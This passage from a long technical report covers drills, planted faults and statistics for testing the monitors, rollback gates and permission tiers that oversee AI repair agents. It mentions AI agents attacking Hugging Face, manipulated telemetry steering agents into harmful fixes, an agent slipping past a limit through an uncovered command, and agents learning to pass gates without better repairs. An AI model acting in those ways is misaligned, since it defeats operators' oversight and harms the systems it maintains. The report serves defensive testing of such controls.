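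Cao and colleagues had predicted in writing that most of the misses would remain, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain this result. But even with the paragraph, three openly available models missed between 84% and 100% of failures in AppWorld. A team should tell its agent what the checks are for, then plant changes to see whether the checks have improved.

The checks also raised many false alarms. In Seaquest, Codex's original checks went off in 21% of unchanged runs, while the rule on outcomes went off in 5% or less. The researchers also built a general monitor that learned the normal range of many measurements from 20 ordinary runs. It missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures but raised an alarm for 69% of the programs that still worked after a change. It detected changes well but couldn't separate harmful ones from harmless ones. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind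 of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors missed nothing but went off in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

The results also varied with who wrote the changes. The researchers wrote nine of the Seaquest changes, and separate AI sessions that hadn't seen the programs wrote the other 16. Codex's checks missed 39% of the failures under the researchers' changes and 59% under the AI sessions' changes. For the later programs written under the standard instructions, the figures were 38% and 69%. This is a good reason to have someone who hasn't seen the alert rules choose the planted events. However, the two sets contain different kinds of change, and five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all the Seaquest programs, so a few unusual changes could account for much of the gap.

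The percentages are rough for the same reason, and the 95% interval for Kangaroo runs from 13% to 91%. The programs tested were also games and simulations, and even the web service was far simpler than a real shop.

### People and rare alerts

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

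Some of these misses may be slips. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that correction doesn't help with every type of target. Engineers judge alerts rather than search pictures, so the percentages don't apply to them, but the shop could still make it easy to reopen an alert dismissed too quickly.

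On-call engineers get many alerts that need no action. Google warns that people who get too many pages start to skim or ignore them, and sometimes miss a real one. The team running Google's Bigtable database once got so many alerts that it often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave the engineers time to fix the underlying faults.

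Many airport X-ray machines have software that occasionally inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software tells them the threat was planted. If they let it pass, the software reports the miss. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so these images provide both practice and most of the evidence about how well they would detect one. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe's group found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people detect rare targets afterwards. That supports the idea behind the planted images, but their effect on the detection of real bombs is hard to measure.

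The shop could similarly plant an alert and reveal the drill once the engineer has written down a first action. If the engineer gets 50 pages a month and one is real, four planted incidents would raise the share that need action from 2% to about 9%. Removing 40 false alarms instead would raise it to 10% and let the engineer sleep more. The team should therefore reduce false alarms first, then use planted incidents to measure how well people respond.

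### Whether to tell the responders beforehand

An announced drill is enough to test the equipment. If an engineer is expecting a page at noon and the system has the wrong number, the engineer will notice that the page didn't arrive. But the engineer will probably respond faster than at three in the morning, because they are sitting next to the phone. A fixed schedule can also teach people to ignore the alarm. If a real fire broke out in a Belgian office building at noon on the first Thursday of the month, many people would probably stay at their desks.

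Unannounced drills give a more realistic measure, but they can do harm. An engineer who believes that checkout is failing may move all the traffic to another data center or tell customers about an outage that doesn't exist. Frequent unannounced drills can also lead people to dismiss a real page as another drill.

Airport screeners know that the software plants images but not when, a compromise that would suit most teams. The shop can tell its engineers to expect two or three drills this quarter, agree with them on the hours, and keep the exact times secret. The tester tells one senior engineer and the customer support desk the exact time, watches every action, and ends the drill before anyone makes a risky change. If a real incident begins, the tester cancels the drill at once and tells everyone which alerts were planted.

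Teams should announce the first few drills so that people can learn the procedure and obvious faults can be fixed. For example, a team can find out that the paging service has an old phone number without waking anyone at night.

### Alerts that a repair hides

A repair agent can remove a symptom before anyone learns of the problem. For example, the payment service's cache keeps growing until the program stalls. If the agent restarts the service every 20 minutes, and the alert fires only after five minutes of slow payments, the service restarts 72 times a day and nobody is alerted. People may first notice the problem on a busy day, when the cache fills faster than the agent can react.

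Intercom's *Stop monitoring systems; start monitoring outcomes* describes one way to avoid this. Intercom makes customer service software and tracks how many messages its customers send. If that number drops shortly after a release, the system rolls the release back automatically, but it also pages an engineer and an incident commander. Intercom calls the number a "heartbeat metric". It measures whether customers can use the product, unlike a heartbeat alert, which checks whether the alerting system is working.

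Paging someone after every successful repair would create the noise that Google warns about, since it argues that an alert needing only a robotic response shouldn't be a page. The shop can instead record each repair in a list that an engineer reads the next morning, and page someone only when the agent makes the same repair for the third time in an hour. To test this, the tester plants a fault in staging that returns ten minutes after each restart. The third restart should cause a page.

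The repair agent can also interfere with a drill. If it fixes a planted fault within 40 seconds, the alert rule's condition may never be met, and the drill won't test the later steps. The tester should count that event separately, then repeat it with the agent paused.

### Misleading measurements

The alert and the repair agent both depend on telemetry, the measurements and logs that a system sends out. If the error counter freezes at its normal value of 0.1%, the alert won't fire, even during a complete outage. In staging, the tester can freeze the counter and make every payment fail. The program that places test orders from outside should then raise the alarm, because it doesn't use the counter.

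Attackers can also manipulate the telemetry that AI repair agents read and so lead them to harmful fixes, as researchers showed at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. To test for this in staging, the tester can plant a false log entry that names a decoy setting as the cause of an outage. The agent should look for other evidence or ask a person, and it should leave the decoy setting unchanged.

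### OpenAI's 30-minute target

OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models during training and testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

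Both figures are targets, and OpenAI doesn't give measured times. The first also leaves out the time between the start of the activity and its surfacing by the monitoring system. If that took 20 minutes and each later stage took its full 30, the activity could continue for 80 minutes even if both targets were met.

To measure all of this, a tester could run a script in an isolated environment that imitates an attempt to reach an off-limits decoy server. The tester would record when the attempt began, the monitoring system flagged it, the alert went out, the page arrived and the activity stopped. A script is safer than a misbehaving model, but it has no internal activity for the first detectors to inspect. Testing those detectors would require a model instructed to make the same harmless attempt. OpenAI says it is investing in automated attacks to test its isolation continuously, and those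 attacks could also serve as planted events for testing the alerts.

Even if all 20 planted events led to an alert within 30 minutes, the true share of such events that do so could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. The drill should also include harmless activity that looks suspicious, to measure how often the teams pause work unnecessarily.

The rule to pause when in doubt is sensible because an undecided team then stops the activity instead of letting it run. But a person has to pause it, so the activity keeps running if nobody answers the page. In the shop's drill, engineers failed to acknowledge three of the 16 pages in time. OpenAI could test for this problem by telling the people on call not to respond to one planted event and checking whether anything stops the activity after 30 minutes.

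## What drill results prove and how often to repeat them

Suppose the checkout service's gates stop 36 of 40 injected faults, a catch rate of 90%. Another 40 faults of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different rate, because each drill tests only a sample of the bad changes that could occur. The team needs to know how far the 90% could be from the true rate before relying on it.

### Reading a score

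Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would include the true rate in at least 95% of such drills. For 36 catches out of 40, the interval runs from about 76% to 97%. Gates that caught 76% of such faults would stop 36 or more of the 40 in about 2.5% of drills, and gates that caught 97% would stop 36 or fewer about as often.

A gate that catches all 40 faults in a drill could still have a miss rate of about 7%. A gate that misses 7.2% of faults has a 5% chance of catching 40 in a row (0.928⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of faults gives a quick approximation of that miss rate, here 7.5%.

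| Faults injected without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To show that a gate misses fewer than 1% of faults, the tester needs 299 injections with no misses, or 473 if one fault is missed. The tester should choose the number of injections beforehand, because someone who keeps injecting faults until the score looks good will overstate the catch rate.

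These figures also assume that every injection is a new example of what could go wrong. If the tester submits the three-second payment timeout 299 times to a check with fixed rules, it will return the same result each time, and the team will learn about only one fault. Repeats are useful when chance affects the result, as with a canary or a model reviewer, but they measure only how reliably the gate catches that fault.

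If the shop requires a catch rate of at least 90%, a score of 36 out of 40 doesn't settle whether the gates meet that requirement. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents whose behavior varies between runs, includes an "inconclusive" verdict for such cases. A pass lets a new version go live, a failure blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. After an inconclusive drill, the shop has reason to inject more faults and leave the repair agent's permissions unchanged in the meantime.

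### Separate scores for each kind of fault

The 90% also depends on which faults the tester chose. Suppose that, of the 40 faults, the gates stop all 30 that cause visible errors but only six of the ten that are silent. If half of the repair agent's real mistakes are silent, the gates will stop only about 80% of its mistakes. The team can adjust for this only if it scores each class of fault separately.

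Scoring each class separately means smaller samples, though. Forty faults spread over the seven classes in the shop's catalogue give about six per class, and six catches out of six are compatible with a true catch rate of 61%. Zhang and colleagues mark two groups in their tests of the food-ordering agent as too small to rely on, one with a single test and one with three. A team that can't run 40 faults per class should draw most of its faults from the classes that could do the most damage.

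Each score should appear with the results for harmless controls, which are just as uncertain. Even if the gates let all 20 controls through, they could still be rejecting up to 14% of good repairs.

The team also can't work out from a catch rate alone how many bad changes will reach customers. If the agent makes 1,000 changes a year, 2% of them are bad and the gates miss 10% of those, two bad changes get through. If the agent used a worse model and 10% of its changes were bad, ten would get through the same gates. The team has to estimate the share of bad changes from its own records, because the tester decides how many faults a drill contains.

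### When two gates miss the same faults

Two gates that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent. Suppose the shop's rollback trigger and a slower monitor read the same error counter. A patch that reports failed payments as "pending" gets past both. If all their misses are shared like this, the pair still misses 10% of faults.

To measure the overlap, the tester has to send every fault to both gates. In normal operation, the second gate never sees what the first one stopped, so for the drill the first gate should record its verdict and let the fault continue. With 200 faults, the results might look like this:

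| | Second gate stopped it | Second gate missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First gate stopped it | 171 | 9 |
| First gate missed it | 9 | 11 |

Each gate missed 20 of the 200 injected faults, or 10%. If the misses were independent, the second gate would have missed about two of the 20 that got past the first. It missed 11, so the pair let through 5.5% of the faults, more than five times the 1% the team might have assumed.

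The phi coefficient expresses the overlap as one number, which is 0 for unrelated misses and 1 when both gates miss exactly the same faults:

φ = (171 × 11 − 9 × 9) / √(180 × 20 × 180 × 20) = 1,800 / 3,600 = 0.5

A drill with 40 faults is too small for this, since each gate would miss only about four. The team can instead save every fault that one gate misses, from any drill, and run it through the other.

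Adding more language models as reviewers may help less than a team expects. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and phi averaged 0.39 between any two of them. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

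Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This formula applies to majority votes, but most pipelines stop a change as soon as one gate rejects it. For them, the more relevant figure is that all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli would have expected fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Judging sentences is a different task from reviewing patches, and people often disagree about the right answer, so code reviewers' errors could overlap less or more than these did.

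Using models from different developers reduces shared errors only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two models that differed only in their training random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

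Failures with a shared cause can account for most of a system's downtime even when they are a small share of all failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides on safety equipment, give an example with three pressure sensors, of which two must work. They assume that 10% of sensor failures have a cause that disables all three at once. Those shared causes then account for about 87% of the time that the system is out of action.

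The shop would therefore gain more from a second gate that uses different evidence, such as the results of its regular test orders.

### How often to repeat a drill

A gate can break the day after it passes a drill. Engineers who look after emergency valves in chemical plants have the same problem, because a valve can stick without anyone noticing until it has to close. They check for these hidden failures at fixed intervals with what they call proof tests. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, covers how to calculate how often a safeguard will be out of action. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes a related standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, which requires companies to use such a calculation to decide how often to test.

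The basic formula is easy to derive. Let λ be the number of times a year that a gate breaks silently, and τ the time between drills in years. If λτ is small, it is roughly the chance that the gate breaks during one interval. The break comes on average halfway through, so the gate stays broken for about τ/2 until the next drill exposes it:

Average unavailability ≈ λτ × (τ/2) / τ = λτ/2

For a gate that breaks about once in two years, λ is 0.5. The right-hand column of the table gives the expected number of failed checkout requests, on the assumptions explained below it:

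| Time between drills | Share of time the gate is broken | Failed requests per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% (exactly, 21%) | 32,600 |
| One month | 2% | 10,300 |
| One week | 0.5% | 31,900 |

The formula gives too high a figure at long intervals because it uses a straight line for the chance that the gate has already broken, which actually rises more slowly as time passes. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the exact version, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), which gives 21% for yearly drills.

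Requests fail during drills and when a bad change arrives while the trigger is broken. Each live rollback drill causes up to 600 failures, so weekly drills cause up to 31,200 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year of a change that would cause 1.5 million failures, a permanently broken trigger would lead to an expected 150,000 failed requests a year, and a trigger that is broken 2% of the time would lead to about 3,000. The total is lowest with a drill every six or seven weeks. If the tester uses only orders from test accounts, the drill causes almost no failures for customers and the shop can run it every week.

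More frequent drills can't make up for a gate that misses faults even when it works. If a working gate misses 10%, going from monthly to weekly drills cuts the overall miss rate only from about 11.8% to 10.4%. The team would do better to improve the gate.

The failure rate is usually the hardest number to get. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component that fails twice in a million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, but with 25 such components, engineers would find a failure roughly every two years. The shop can pool results from its gates in the same way. If it finds five silent breaks in ten similar gates over a year, the estimated rate is 0.5 breaks per gate per year, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 1.2. Until it has such records, it should drill often at first and space the drills out only if the gates keep passing.

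A drill that tests only part of the gate leaves the other parts broken for much longer. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial control equipment, splits the formula in two. The failures that a test can detect last until the next test, and the others can last for the rest of the safeguard's life. Suppose the shop's monthly drill can detect 80% of the ways its trigger might break, and the team replaces the trigger every two years:

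Unavailability ≈ (0.8 × 0.5 × 1/12)/2 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 2)/2 ≈ 1.7% + 10% ≈ 12%

Weekly drills would lower this only to about 10%. If the error counter is the part the drill skips, adding it to the drill would lower this much further.

If the team takes a week to fix a broken trigger and the repair agent keeps working meanwhile, the repair time also adds about one percentage point to the unavailability. Lundteigen and Rausand leave this time out when the protected equipment is in a safe state during the repair, and the shop can do the same if it pauses the agent until the trigger is fixed.

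### Drills after a change

The formula assumes that a gate is equally likely to break on any day. That may be roughly true of a valve, but software gates usually break when somebody changes them or something they depend on. A fixed schedule would give the shop's trigger an average of two weeks to fail unnoticed after a bad edit, even with monthly drills. The team should therefore also run a drill after every change that could affect a gate:

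| Change | Drill to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model for the repair agent | Planted events, plus faults taken from the new model's own bad patches |
| New prompt or model for the reviewer | The faulty patches and the harmless controls |
| New rollback threshold | Weaker and stronger versions of one fault, and a release of the unchanged version |
| New permission | Attempts to change decoy settings from the agent's account |
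| Renamed metric or alert label | A planted fault that should end in a page |

AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends running an agent's failure tests automatically whenever its behavior changes, and blocking the release if the results get worse. It also suggests adding scenarios every quarter, including failures from recent incidents.

A team needs to test a new repair model with fresh faults even if the gates stay the same, because the model may make mistakes that the old one didn't. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company may change it without the team's knowledge. The team can record the model version with each drill and run a few faults and controls through the reviewer every night, which costs little and puts no customers at risk.

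### Estimating how many faults got through

Injected faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain undiscovered. The computer scientist Harlan Mills suggested this in internal memoranda, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. The idea comes from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing marked fish and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

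In the report's example, an engineer plants 20 errors in a program that already has 80. A second engineer, who doesn't know which errors are planted, finds 25, of which six are planted and 19 are original. The second engineer has found 30% of the planted errors. If the original errors are equally easy to find, the 19 are also about 30% of the total:

Original errors ≈ 19 / (6/20) ≈ 63

The true number is 80, so the estimate is too low but not absurd. Small samples make it unstable. If five of the same 25 errors had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with four it would have been 105.

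The shop could use the method to estimate how many bad repairs its gates let through. Suppose that over three months the gates stop 18 of 20 injected faults and nine real bad repairs. If the gates catch real bad repairs at the same 90% rate, the estimate is ten, one of which got through. But if the agent's own mistakes are harder to detect and the gates catch only half of them, there were 18 bad repairs, and nine got through.

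This error is likely in practice, because Mahmud's hardware reviewers missed a larger share of real bugs than of mutants. They caught 476 real bugs and missed 28, but an estimate based on those 476 and their results for the mutants would have put the number missed at about nine.

Rome Air Development Center's report discusses sorting errors by difficulty and estimating each group separately as a partial remedy. It also describes an alternative without planted errors. Two engineers search the same program independently, and the overlap between their lists takes the place of the planted errors found. If both find mostly the easy errors, the estimate is too low, and if they search in very different ways, it is too high. The shop can try this with two independent reviews of last quarter's repairs.

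### Unforeseen faults and tuning to the catalogue

These estimates apply only to faults like those in the catalogue. Philipp first tried to avoid this limit by telling AI agents to invent ways past his gates, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work or stopped it partway. He concedes that the fixed catalogue he used instead tests the gates only against attacks somebody could name.

He also describes a fault that no gate in his system would stop. The specification of one checker requires that every proof it accepts is valid, but hardly restricts what it may reject. A checker that secretly rejected some valid proofs would therefore satisfy the specification. The shop has the same gap if its checks require that nobody is charged without an order, but none requires that customers can place orders.

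A team can estimate how much its catalogue leaves out. After each real bad change, someone checks whether the catalogue already had a fault of that kind. If four of the last ten had no counterpart, the drill scores cover only some of what goes wrong. With more records, the team can use a rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate the chance that the next bad change will be of a type not seen before. The estimate is the share of recorded changes that were the only one of their type, so eight out of 50 gives a chance of about 16%.

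Gates also become tuned to the faults in the catalogue. If the shop's gates miss four of 40 faults and the team writes four new rules, the gates will probably catch all 40 on a re-run. As with Philipp's re-run, the catch rate for other faults may hardly have changed.

To estimate how well the gates stop new faults, the team can test them with held-out faults, which nobody who works on the gates sees before the drill. Suppose the gates stop all 40 faults in the familiar catalogue but only 15 of 20 held-out ones. The estimate for new faults is then 75%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 91%. Once engineers have used the five misses to repair the gates, those 20 faults join the regular catalogue and the tester needs new held-out ones. The old faults can still show whether a later change breaks something that used to work.

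*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate software, has 700 hand-written faults whose records the agents never see. A collection that large would let a team draw a different sample for each drill. Its categories come from a study of incidents, so they depend less on the writers' imagination. Cao and colleagues rewrote the instructions for agents that wrote their own checks, then tested the resulting programs on nine changes written earlier that they hadn't used to prepare the new instructions.

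Faults written by outsiders can expose gaps that the gate's builders overlook. The outsiders might be engineers from another team, customer support staff who know customers' complaints, or AI sessions that have read the service's description but not its gates' rules. Authors who all use the same language model may share its blind spots, so it helps to have people write some of the faults.

A drill score becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. If a manager promises a bonus for a 95% catch rate, the quickest way to reach it is to add easy faults or drop the hard ones as unrealistic. A repair agent that learns from its gates' decisions may also get better at passing them without making better repairs. The people responsible for the gates therefore shouldn't choose the faults or decide which ones to exclude. The team can reward testers for finding new faults that the gates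 miss, and should report the number of new faults with every score.

### Tying the agent's permissions to drill results

Several designs let a repair agent earn permissions. Malik's design has five levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that refines its own procedures. An agent moves up after sustained good results on every measure, such as the time it takes to resolve incidents and how often people override it. If it fails too often on one type of incident, it automatically moves down for that type. A post on the AWS architecture blog describes a similar scheme.

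These measures mostly cover the agent's repairs. An agent with a good record could be promoted even though its rollback trigger has been broken for months, and its first bad repair would then reach everybody. A safer rule requires both a good record and recent drills of the gates that would limit the damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* supports this approach by defining each level of autonomy as a contract that specifies the permitted tools, the required evidence, the gates and the way to undo a change.

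The team should grant permissions for one type of action at a time, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends, because a hundred successful restarts are no evidence about code patches. The same work criticizes a proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve 95% of its actions unchanged, because nobody has measured whether that cutoff is safe. How reliable the percentage is also depends on the number of actions reviewed. Nineteen approvals out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 75%, while 950 out of 1,000 put it between about 93% and 96%.

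For configuration edits, the shop might use these levels:

| What the agent may do | Drill results required |
|---|---|
| Suggest edits for a person to apply | None |
| Apply edits after a person approves them | Every attempt to change a decoy setting fails, and rollback works in staging |
| Apply edits to the canary by itself | 59 held-out faults without a miss, acceptable results on the controls, and a live rollback drill in the past seven weeks |
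| Extend edits to every server by itself | 299 held-out faults without a miss, and the same live drill |

The 59 and 299 faults correspond to highest plausible miss rates of 5% and 1%. Most of the faults can go through the pre-release checks and staging, where they don't affect customers. The thresholds are a judgment about acceptable damage, and the shop should set them higher for code patches, which can do more harm. Some actions should never become automatic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example policy that requires a person to confirm every destructive command, whatever the agent's record.

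Each permission should expire when the live drill supporting it is more than seven weeks old or when the team installs a new model. The agent then goes back to asking for approval until somebody repeats the drill. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for tracking the evidence behind coding agents' claims, includes automatic demotion when a model upgrade worsens results on repeated tests.

The response to a miss should depend on what failed. If a gate misses an injected configuration edit, the agent loses its permission to make such edits without approval, even though it did nothing wrong, because that permission relied on the gate. The agent keeps its permissions for other types of action unless they depend on the same gate. It regains the lost permission after engineers repair the gate, re-run the old catalogue and inject a new set of held-out faults without a miss. If they leave the gate as it is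 and attribute the miss to chance, they need 473 faults with no further miss to support the 1% limit again.

If the agent gets around a limit, for example by changing a decoy setting through a command that the rules don't cover, it should lose write access for every type of action until the team understands how it did so. Requiring a person's approval isn't enough, because the agent has already acted outside the approval process. A fault that never took effect shouldn't count against the agent, but the tester has to repeat the injection.

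The repair agent must not be able to influence these decisions. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent can request more authority and its results can count as evidence, but it can't decide whether the evidence is enough or raise its own limit. The shop should store drill results and permissions where the agent's account can't edit them.

Automatic demotion is also a safeguard, and it can fail without anyone noticing. To check it, the tester records a miss for a dummy agent that has permission to edit one decoy setting, then tries the edit from that agent's account. The platform should refuse the edit.
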